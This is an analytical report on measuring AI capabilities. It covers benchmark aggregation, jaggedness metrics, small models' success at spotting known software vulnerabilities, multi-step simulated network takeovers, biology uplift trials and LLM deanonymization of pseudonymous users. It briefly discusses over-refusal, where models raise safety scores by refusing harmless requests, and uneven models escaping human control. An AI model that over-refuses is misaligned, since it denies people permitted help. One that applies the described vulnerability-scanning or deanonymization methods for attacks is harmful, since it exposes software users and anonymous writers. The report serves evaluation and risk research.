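*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, applies this to 100 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Two dimensions stood out, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety. The method predicted whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly with 79% accuracy, compared with 70% for assuming that the model does as well on each question as on the benchmark overall. Part of the improvement must come from knowing which questions are hard. The method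 got about a fifth of its predictions wrong because of a mixture of luck and unevenness in the models' abilities that two dimensions don't capture.

For ranking models on questions drawn at random, though, the plain benchmark average did slightly better than BenchMIRT.

GPT-5 always solved some tasks and never solved others, which suggests that a model's ability can vary widely within a benchmark. But METR's breakdown doesn't establish that the tasks GPT-5 always solved have anything in common. A cluster of similar tasks would be a local capability, but an attacker would find it hard to exploit GPT-5's success on unrelated ones.

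One of Ai2's results supports the use of aggregate scores. WMDP is a benchmark of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, on which models earn points by not supplying the knowledge. Its scores had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning, so models that reason better generally gave more of the dangerous answers. Squaring the correlation gives a shared variance of 79%, almost the same as in Zhu's data. General ability was a good guide to hazardous knowledge in this set of models, all of them released by March 2025. But WMDP, too, is an average over many questions, and a model can earn points on it by refusing.

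### Tests of safe behaviour

Most safety benchmarks measure propensities rather than abilities. They test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones and tells the truth. A low correlation between two such benchmarks does not show whether the model's abilities are uneven, so their results should be considered separately from evidence about abilities.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, so developers could present gains in general capability as progress in safety. Ai2 similarly found that BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with Ai2's safety dimension. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), however, correlated strongly with the safety dimension.

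In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark, then looked for factors behind those estimates in the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two together explained 69%, and three together explained 77%. They name the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but acknowledge that the data don't clearly settle whether there are two or three.

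An overall safety score built from these benchmarks would be hard to interpret. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and their scores had a correlation of 0.89, so including both counts nearly the same thing twice. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering requests that only look harmful, and its correlations with the other two benchmarks were between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refuses more requests of every kind can therefore raise its average while becoming less useful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness.

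Models with the same scores on every benchmark still behaved differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test could not tell apart on any of the eight benchmarks. On the full set of about 5,000 questions, the two models in such a pair typically received different scores on 1,052, or roughly one in five. Some of these differences are random, because the same model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

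In *DeepSight*, a safety toolkit from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared models on several severe risks and found that no model was safest on all of them. Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the better models overall, ranked last on manipulation, while some models with low overall rankings led in particular categories. Rankings can exaggerate such reversals, since the last model may be only a few points behind the first. Results like these indicate to an attacker which model is likely to cooperate with a given request, but not which one can carry it out well.

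### Unevenness compared with people

The general factor can explain nearly all the variance even when models are far better at some things than at others, because the analyses put every benchmark on a common scale, which removes differences in average level between fields. If every model were excellent at algebra and terrible at using a mouse, and the better models were slightly better at both, one factor would explain all the variance in their scores. People would still call these models jagged, because they usually judge jaggedness against human performance.

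METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares AI ability across fields by applying the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks, using leading models up to early 2025. The 50% horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from about 50 to 200 minutes or more. For tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons in most fields, including computer use, were doubling every two to six months, but computer use was about two years behind the rest. Self-driving improved much more slowly.

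The estimates are rough because, for many benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The gap in computer use may also have had a narrow cause, since inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures on one of the two benchmarks, according to its designers. METR has since said it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

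Offensive cybersecurity looked like one of the models' weaker fields in June 2025. Peters (2025) found in *extending cyber task horizons* that the best models then had a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes over five benchmarks, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every five months. METR's figure for software and research tasks in the original study was around 100 minutes. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Peters gave the models only one attempt at each task. But anyone who inferred attack skills from general software skills would, if anything, have overestimated them.

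An aggregate score can still be useful when all models are uneven in the same way. An evaluator who knows that horizons in one field are typically a fiftieth of those in another can convert between them. The conversion fails for a model that departs from the common pattern, and the leftover variance measures how much models depart from it.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to put numbers on a model's unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start with a jaggedness profile, which gives the model's score on each task relative to people:

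z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

They then clip z, so that anything above a limit C counts as C and anything below −C counts as −C. They suggest a C of 3, to stop a few extreme results from dominating. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped values over all N tasks:

J = √( [ (z₁ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)² ] / N )

where z̄ is their average. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of 0.

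Their worked example compares two Gemini models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The human average on AIME is 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which gives a z-score of 1.99.

| Model | z, mathematics | z, visual puzzles | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
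| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

By this measure the newer model is much smoother. But with only two tasks, J is just half the distance between the two values, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers purely as an illustration. They also compare the models with mathematics experts on one task and with people in general on the other, so a z of 2 means different things in the two columns.

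J would be a poor way to detect dangerous strengths. Gemini 3 Pro is better than its predecessor at both tasks, including the one where its predecessor was already strong, but its J is lower because it improved more at the other task. The index also treats strengths and weaknesses alike. A model that matches the human average on nine tasks and is three standard deviations above it on the tenth has a J of 0.9, and so does a model that is three standard deviations below average on the tenth. If the strong model were ten standard deviations above average on that task, clipping would keep its J at 0.9. Adding 90 more tasks on which it matches the human average would lower its J to 0.3, much as a few tasks have little effect on the overall score of a large benchmark.

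The profile is more informative than the index, but it can show only the categories someone chose. Morris and colleagues discuss lists that range from ten or twenty cognitive abilities to about 14,000 professional skills, and note that too few categories may conceal important peaks while too many become unwieldy. A test's maximum score also limits how much ability it can measure. A perfect score on AIME gives a z of only 2.5, even if the model could solve much harder problems.

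Morris and colleagues see safety risks whether a model's abilities are even or uneven. A model with exceptional ability in one narrow field may lack the common sense to use it safely, and people who track only general capability could be unprepared for a sudden peak in one ability. But a very uneven model may depend on humans to fill its gaps, which makes it less likely to escape human control. They add that catastrophic acts, such as a biological attack, usually require more than one narrow skill. That argument applies best to a model acting alone, since a capable attacker can supply the missing skills.

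They also argue that dangerous peaks become more likely as general ability rises. They offer no data for this, but it follows from arithmetic even if models become no more uneven. For example, a score of 70% on some test might mark a dangerous ability, and scores might scatter around the level predicted by general ability with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. A model with a predicted score of 50% would then have about a 1 in 700 chance of reaching 70%, and a model with a predicted score of 60% would have about a 1 in 15 chance.

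## Can models with low overall scores find serious software flaws?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and reported that the model, working on its own, had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers. The flaws were in every major operating system and web browser, and one had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic at first released the model only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so they could begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

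That head start matters less if weaker models can already do the same. Within two days, AISLE published tests suggesting that small, cheap models could do at least part of it. AISLE sells its own system for finding and fixing flaws, which can use models from several developers, so it benefits if customers conclude that they don't need Mythos.

### What AISLE tested

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, describes how AISLE tested eight small or cheap models on flaws that Anthropic had publicised. AISLE cut out the function (a short, self-contained section of a program) that contained each flaw and gave it to the models, with some explanation of what the code was for and, in places, a hint about what to consider. Each model had to answer in one go, without using tools or running any code.

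One flaw was in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, and could let an outsider take complete control of a machine. All eight models found it. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses only 3.6 billion of them at a time. It can run on a good laptop, according to Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025).

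The 27-year-old flaw was in OpenBSD, a related operating system, and is much harder to see because spotting it takes several steps of mathematical reasoning. Fort graded the answers from A+ to F. gpt-oss-120b, which uses 5.1 billion parameters at a time, got the A+ for recovering the full public analysis and proposing essentially the same fix as OpenBSD's developers. Kimi K2 got an A− for a partial version of this answer. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, got an F for calling the OpenBSD code "robust".

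The third test used a short Java program that looks like it has a textbook vulnerability but is safe. gpt-oss-20b was right about it and gpt-oss-120b was wrong. Fort tried more than 25 models on this program and describes the results as close to inverse scaling, meaning that small models beat large ones, but his full list is more mixed. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both leading models when AISLE first ran the test in May 2025, were right in all three of their runs, and several small models were wrong. Anthropic's models mostly failed, but the more recent Claude Opus 4.6 passed.

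Because the ranking changed from one test to the next, Fort concludes that there is no stable best model for cybersecurity.

### Overall scores beside the results

Three of the eight models have overall scores from August 2025 that can be compared. Artificial Analysis gave gpt-oss-120b a 58 on its Intelligence Index and gpt-oss-20b a 48. Willison (2025) quotes the firm's score of 59 for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, though AISLE may have used a different version. The FreeBSD results come from a later round, in which AISLE ran each model three times on the original function and three times on the patched version, which fixed the flaw.

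| Model | Overall score | OpenBSD flaw | Harmless Java code | FreeBSD flaw found | Patched FreeBSD code recognised as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 59 | B− | Right | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | A+ | Wrong | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 | C | Right | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b differed by only one point overall, too little to predict that R1 would reject the key step in the OpenBSD analysis and gpt-oss-120b would get all of it. The ten-point gap between the two gpt-oss models was more predictive, but the lower-scoring model did better on the Java program.

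*AI capabilities progress has sped up*, from Epoch AI, gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 139.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an interval from 134.5 to 142.7. That is level with GPT-5 nano, a small version of GPT-5, and about ten points below GPT-5. Once someone had shown it where to look, a model with a fairly modest overall score produced an expert-level analysis of a flaw that had gone unfixed for 27 years.

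Scores from other dates don't belong in the table, because Artificial Analysis keeps revising its index. *Qwen3.5 35B A3B vs gpt-oss-20b*, a later Artificial Analysis comparison, lists gpt-oss-20b at 15 instead of 48. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Gemma 4 31B in the same range as GPT-5, so Gemma probably has a higher overall score than gpt-oss-120b. But it found only part of the OpenBSD flaw and got a B+.

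However, each of these tests used a single piece of code, and rankings on single items often reverse even when one model is better overall. If one model gets 60% of such items right and another gets 50%, independently of each other, the weaker model will succeed where the stronger one fails on 20% of items. AISLE's reversals are therefore compatible with a strong general factor. Three runs on the same function add little evidence, because they show only whether a model is consistent on that function. To establish a local capability in the sense used here, AISLE would have to show that gpt-oss-120b does unexpectedly well on many flaws of the same kind.

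### False alarms

AISLE tested the patched function only because a reader, Chase Brower, had first given it to gpt-oss-20b, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and repeated it with six models, running each three times on the original code and three times on the patched code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched code. On the patched code, gpt-oss-120b was right in all three runs, Qwen3 32B in two, Codestral in one, and the other three models in none.

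In *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of AISLE's results, one commenter pointed out that finding the flaw in 18 out of 18 runs means little beside that figure. A program that always printed "vulnerable" would get the same result.

False alarms matter more when real flaws are rare. Suppose that one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that a model flags every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. For every 1,000 functions, it will raise about 667 alarms, of which one is real. Checking an alarm at random then has a 0.15% chance of finding the flaw, which is barely better than the 0.1% chance from checking any function at random. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower than two-thirds, since a patched function looks almost exactly like the flawed one and most functions don't. But even a rate of 5% would produce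 about 50 false alarms for every real flaw.

Three correct runs are also too few to show that gpt-oss-120b avoids wrongly flagging patched code. A model that made this mistake half the time would still get all three runs right one time in eight.

Larger and newer models also raise many false alarms. *The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, introduces the Deception Benchmark, which tests whether models can tell real vulnerabilities from code that looks risky but is safe. About half of its 9,695 scored samples are vulnerable. Some pairs of samples differ by a small fix, while others have the same code in different surroundings, for example with a network rule that blocks the attack. AWS tested each of 12 models with a direct question and with a prompt that asked for proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

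| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Safe code flagged | Real flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Direct | 58.8% | 84.2% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Proof | 72.2% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | 54.9% | 92.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proof | 58.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Direct | 77.3% | 41.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof | 79.3% | 24.9% | 16.8% |

With the direct question, the 12 models flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe code. The false-alarm rate in AISLE's test was 67%, near the middle of that range, so it doesn't show that small models are especially prone to false alarms. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, was more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol with either prompt, even though GPT-5.6 Sol has a higher overall score.

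However, accuracy on a test where half the code is vulnerable may not be what a user needs. If 100 out of 10,000 similar pieces of code were vulnerable, then with the proof prompt, Llama would find about 56 of the flaws and raise about 1,000 false alarms, while GPT-5.6 Sol would find 77 and raise about 5,800. Someone who has to check every alarm by hand will prefer Llama, but someone who can check alarms automatically may prefer GPT-5.6 Sol.

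AWS's method may also have favoured some models. AWS generated code samples, tried them on leading models and discarded those that a model got right easily. If those leading models were closely related to GPT-5.6 Sol, the benchmark would consist largely of code that models like it tend to get wrong, and an unrelated older model would look better by comparison. AWS also tested the models without tools or repeated checks, so its error rates don't describe complete security products.

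The comparable number for Mythos is missing. Schneier objects in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that nobody can tell whether Anthropic's published examples are representative without knowing how many false alarms were in the model's unfiltered output. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* later reported that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 possible flaws Mythos reported in 281 open-source projects, and that 1,726 of them (90.8%) were real. That is far better than any result in AISLE's tests, but it covers only 8% of the reports. It also reflects Anthropic's whole process, including any filtering.

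### Finding the right code

The other main objection is that AISLE had already done the hardest part. FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code, and AISLE gave the models only the function that contained the flaw. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

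Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much difference it makes. Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws in code, used five models, including three leading commercial ones (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). It gave each model the whole file that contained each flaw and simply asked it to find the vulnerability. This was closer to Anthropic's procedure, in which Mythos worked through whole files. Semgrep ran each model eight times on each file.

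None of the 80 runs produced a complete and correct answer. For the FreeBSD flaw, only two of 40 runs, both by GPT-5.4, named the right function as the main finding. Opus 4.6 mentioned it in seven of its eight runs, but always after naming something else. For the OpenBSD flaw, one of 40 runs, by Qwen 3.6-plus, put the right function first and explained part of the problem. Opus 4.6 missed the flaw in all eight of its runs.

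The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the FreeBSD flaw's mechanism in every run. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the function every time without explaining the mechanism, which shows little ability because the model saw only that function. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 identified all three components of the flaw in one run and two of them in the other seven. Gemini missed the flaw in all eight runs.

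AISLE and Semgrep both tested DeepSeek R1 on the same FreeBSD function, so comparing their results gives some idea of how much AISLE's explanations helped. R1 found the flaw in all of AISLE's runs but, without that context, in at most half of Semgrep's. (Semgrep reports no successes in eight runs in its text, but its run-by-run table appears to show four.) The companies may have used different versions of the model, but the missing context is a likely reason for the lower success rate.

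A model that fails eight times may still succeed on a later attempt, so Semgrep's results don't show that the commercial models can't find these flaws. Semgrep also didn't test Mythos, so nobody knows how it would have done with the same plain request and eight attempts. Vidoc Security got better results from two of the same models. Its *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced the FreeBSD finding and that Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one, for less than $30 per file scanned. How testers set up the search evidently matters a great deal.

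### Fort's reply

To answer the objection, Fort built a deliberately simple scanner, presented in *System Over Model*, that goes through every file in a program. For each file, a cheap model first writes a briefing on what the code does and where untrusted data enters. The scanner then uses that briefing in a second request to look for flaws. It reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds and rejects those that don't hold up. During these rounds, the model can search the rest of the code for text. The models can't run any code.

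Fort used the scanner to run six models on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, testing each model three times on the unpatched file and three times on the patched one. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 unpatched runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 patched runs. Three of the models had also been in the earlier test. With the scanner, their detections fell from nine out of nine runs to six, and their false alarms fell from four out of nine to one.

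This is an improvement, but the patched test counted only reports of that flaw, so a run could pass and still raise false alarms elsewhere in the file.

Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of suspected flaws survived the automatic review. AISLE took the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and examined them with coding assistants and by hand. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and one that appeared to have been in the code for about 26 years. The severity of the second was still under investigation. All of AISLE's scans and tests for the article cost less than $100 in model usage fees.

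GPT-5.4 nano is a good example of uneven ability. It could find errors in an operating system that experts had maintained for decades, but it couldn't reliably put its answers in a standard data format, so Fort had to write a good deal of code to interpret its output.

The reply has limits, most of which Fort states himself. He tried the scanner on 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and it reliably detected only a handful. He doesn't report testing it on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, on which the models' results had differed in his first article. The successes on FreeBSD also relied on people and other AI tools to pick out the real flaws at the end.

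An independent test reached a similar conclusion. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B. The author, who teaches a course on building such systems, at first thought both models had missed the flaw. But Gemma found it in all 17 further scans of the same file. With gpt-oss-20b, a report of the flaw passed the scanner's review in 11 of 14 further attempts.

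The false alarms were more persistent. In the first run, Gemma marked 30 findings as valid, but when clearbluejar read them all against the code, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the famous flaw. Rerunning the scanner is an easy way to recover a missed flaw if the user knows which file to rescan. Otherwise they have to rescan everything, and each pass can produce more false alarms. clearbluejar then added a check that asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. The check cut Gemma's 30 findings to five and gpt-oss-20b's 21 to four. When given the real flaw separately, the check kept it in all five attempts.

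Fort has continued to argue that Mythos isn't far ahead. In a later comment, he wrote that Mythos had found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and that AISLE then scanned it and found six more. He attributed such results to cheaper models trained specifically for the task and good software around them. These results are evidence about AISLE's commercial system, and only indirectly about the small general-purpose models in his first article.

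The most capable model overall can also be mediocre at finding a particular kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested models on known flaws that let users reach data that isn't theirs, and Mythos came 15th out of 17 for the share it found. An open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run did better. Semgrep cautions that it graded Mythos's answers differently and ran Mythos through a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once.

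### From one flaw to a whole attack

An attacker who has found a flaw still has to write an exploit for it. AISLE asked seven of its models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and their written plans earned grades from B to A. It then told the models about a practical obstacle that Mythos had overcome. None proposed Mythos's solution, but several proposed others. AISLE didn't test any of these plans, and Fort says the experiments don't show that open models can find and exploit the flaw from start to finish.

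Mythos's lead is also clearest in building exploits. In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and found the released version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits, so being good only at finding flaws would do little to raise a model's score. Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that still separated the best models, and it considers Mythos's advantage in discovery unclear. It suspects that much of the jump in reported flaws came from a jump in spending, and that Mythos's real advantage in discovery is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better.

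The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests much more of the chain. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

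Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6 was next, averaging 16. Mythos Preview's three successful attempts contributed 32 steps each, so its other seven must have averaged about 18, not much more than Opus 4.6. Only Mythos Preview took over the network, even though the two models' overall averages were fairly close. With only ten attempts each, however, Opus 4.6 may have been unlucky.

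AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The later Mythos was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a second simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

Tests of single skills separated the models much less. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview performed broadly comparably to GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on AISI's isolated tasks. Open-weight models show the same pattern. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on isolated tasks. On the 32-step network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the isolated tasks but fell behind the weaker Claude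 Sonnet 4.5 on the network.

AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because one step was too hard or because it lost track of a long plan. A skilled attacker could make up for either weakness. But the networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that finishes one might still fail against a well-protected company.

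None of AISLE's eight models appears in these network results. The evidence for them covers only one step of an attack. Small models with modest overall scores can recognise some serious flaws when someone else narrows the search and weeds out the false alarms. An attacker with the skill to do the rest could benefit, but AISLE did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack.

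## Are there similar gaps in biology, privacy and persuasion?

AISLE's small models could do one step of an attack, but nobody measured how much they would help an attacker. In biology, privacy and persuasion, researchers have come closer to measuring that, either by watching people work with a model or by having the model do a whole task. The important questions in each field are what the narrow ability was, whether a general benchmark would have revealed it, and whether it changed what a person could do.

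In biology, a very high score on a narrow test came with little measured effect in the laboratory. Experiments on identifying anonymous authors give more reason to worry about narrow abilities, because the model did the whole job for a few dollars each time. The results on persuasion are mixed. A model's overall ability does not reliably predict how persuasive it is, and the effects are large at first but mostly fade.

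### Virology questions

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of practical questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Its developers compared models with expert virologists on questions from each expert's own sub-area. The leading reasoning model did better than 94% of the experts, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The test's lead author, Jasper Götting, is also an author of that paper.

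The experts' average score was only 22.2%. That sounds poor for specialists, but the marking is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability s, independently of the others, then on a question with seven statements

chance of a correct answer = s⁷.

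The experts' score of 22.2% corresponds to an s of about 0.81, and the 5.1% scored by novices with only the internet corresponds to about 0.65. Strict marking therefore turns a moderate difference in judgement into a more than fourfold difference in score. The experts also had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives the experts' score on the text-only questions as 21.1%, so leaving out the images makes little difference.

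A general benchmark would probably have identified the same models as the VCT. For the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) chose models that did well on the VCT and other biology tests. These were the leading general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. That fits the earlier finding that models with better general reasoning also knew more about hazardous subjects. The VCT is therefore poor evidence that models with mediocre general abilities have hidden strengths in virology.

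A general score can rank models against each other, but showing that a model outperforms most virologists requires a test that virologists have also taken.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether novices could use this knowledge. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with several leading models to consult and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had a technical background and could program, did coding and design tasks with either the models or only the internet.

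Over eight sets of tasks, access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, slightly more than the virologists, although the written tests involved only ten people.

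The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. These novices often didn't know when to defer to the model, so the model's own score overstated what they could do with it. Refusals seem to explain little of this gap, since about 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

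The gain also depended on the task. In one exercise, both groups received a scientific paper containing most of what they needed. The group without models scored 58% and the group with models 53%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as no real difference. The models may help most when the hard part is finding the right information. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also found no material uplift in a trial without laboratory work, but the trial was small and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

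### Novices in a laboratory

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to learn practical skills without a teacher. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The five tasks resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

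The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

With numbers this small, we can't conclude that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they actually got, the trial had roughly a two in three chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success, and a one in four chance of missing a tripling. They also pooled results from all five tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could hinder people modestly or help them substantially.

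Even substantial help would have left most novices unable to finish. The interval for the core sequence has an upper limit of 2.62, and multiplying the 6.6% completion rate by 2.62 gives about 17%.

The models did help with parts of the work. For 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people got there with models than without. About 69% of people with models grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. But if the improvement in growing cells had been the only effect, and had carried through to the end, it would have raised the completion rate only from 6.6% to about 8.2%, or roughly one extra person in 77.

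Hong and colleagues found that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got the materials for assembling DNA wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos can demonstrate manual techniques. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

Three of the models in this trial (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) were also available to the novices in the computer study, so the results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

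The trial provides weaker evidence about what more experienced people could do. The review suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that more experienced participants gained more help in growing cells, but nearly all participants were close to beginners. They also warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because the models and people's skill in using them have kept improving.

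### Specialised biological models

General benchmarks can't measure some AI models for biology. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether chatbots refuse dangerous biology requests, notes growing attention to models that help design new proteins and organisms, and concern that somebody could use them to design a pathogen. Many of these models process biological sequences or structures instead of ordinary language, so they can't answer exam questions or repair software, and rankings of general-purpose models don't include them.

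They are the extreme case of an ability that is missing from the test. But their existence doesn't show that they help attackers much in practice. Someone who designs a protein on a computer still has to make it and find out whether it works, which requires the laboratory work that most of the novices failed at. They may be more useful to someone like the skilled attacker in the earlier five-step example, who can do every step except the one the model excels at.

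### Identifying anonymous authors

People who write under a pseudonym have mostly relied on the effort it takes to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of that protection remains. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised what each person had written, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify the person.

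The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues say the same work could take a human investigator hours.

A more controlled test compared the method with an older technique, adapted from one that had linked anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles elsewhere. Each had to match accounts to a fixed list of candidates. When 99% of the matches had to be correct, the older technique linked 0.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, and the method that used language models linked 45.1%. On a harder task, linking Reddit users' accounts across different film communities, the older technique linked 0% and the newer method linked 2.8%.

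Someone with one particular target would find a success rate of 2.8% almost useless. But someone who would be content to expose anybody could run the method on 10,000 such accounts and expect about 280 correct matches, with only about three wrong ones. (This assumes that every account has a match on the list, as in the experiment.)

The 67% probably overstates the danger to people who take care to stay anonymous. People who link a forum account to a professional profile have little reason to hide, and may have mentioned an employer or a home town many times. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also tried the agent on 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. The agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, but the researchers had to judge the matches by hand because they had no list of the scientists' real identities.

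The proportion of correct names would also fall if many of the targets were impossible to identify. In the main experiment, the agent gave a wrong name for 25 of 338 people, or 7.4%, and Lermen and colleagues argue that this rate should carry over to real use. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 pseudonymous authors have left enough traces to be identifiable, and that the agent identifies 67 of them. If it also gives a wrong name for 7.4% of the 1,000, it will produce 74 wrong names, and fewer than half of its answers will be right. An attacker would then have to check each name or risk harassing the wrong person.

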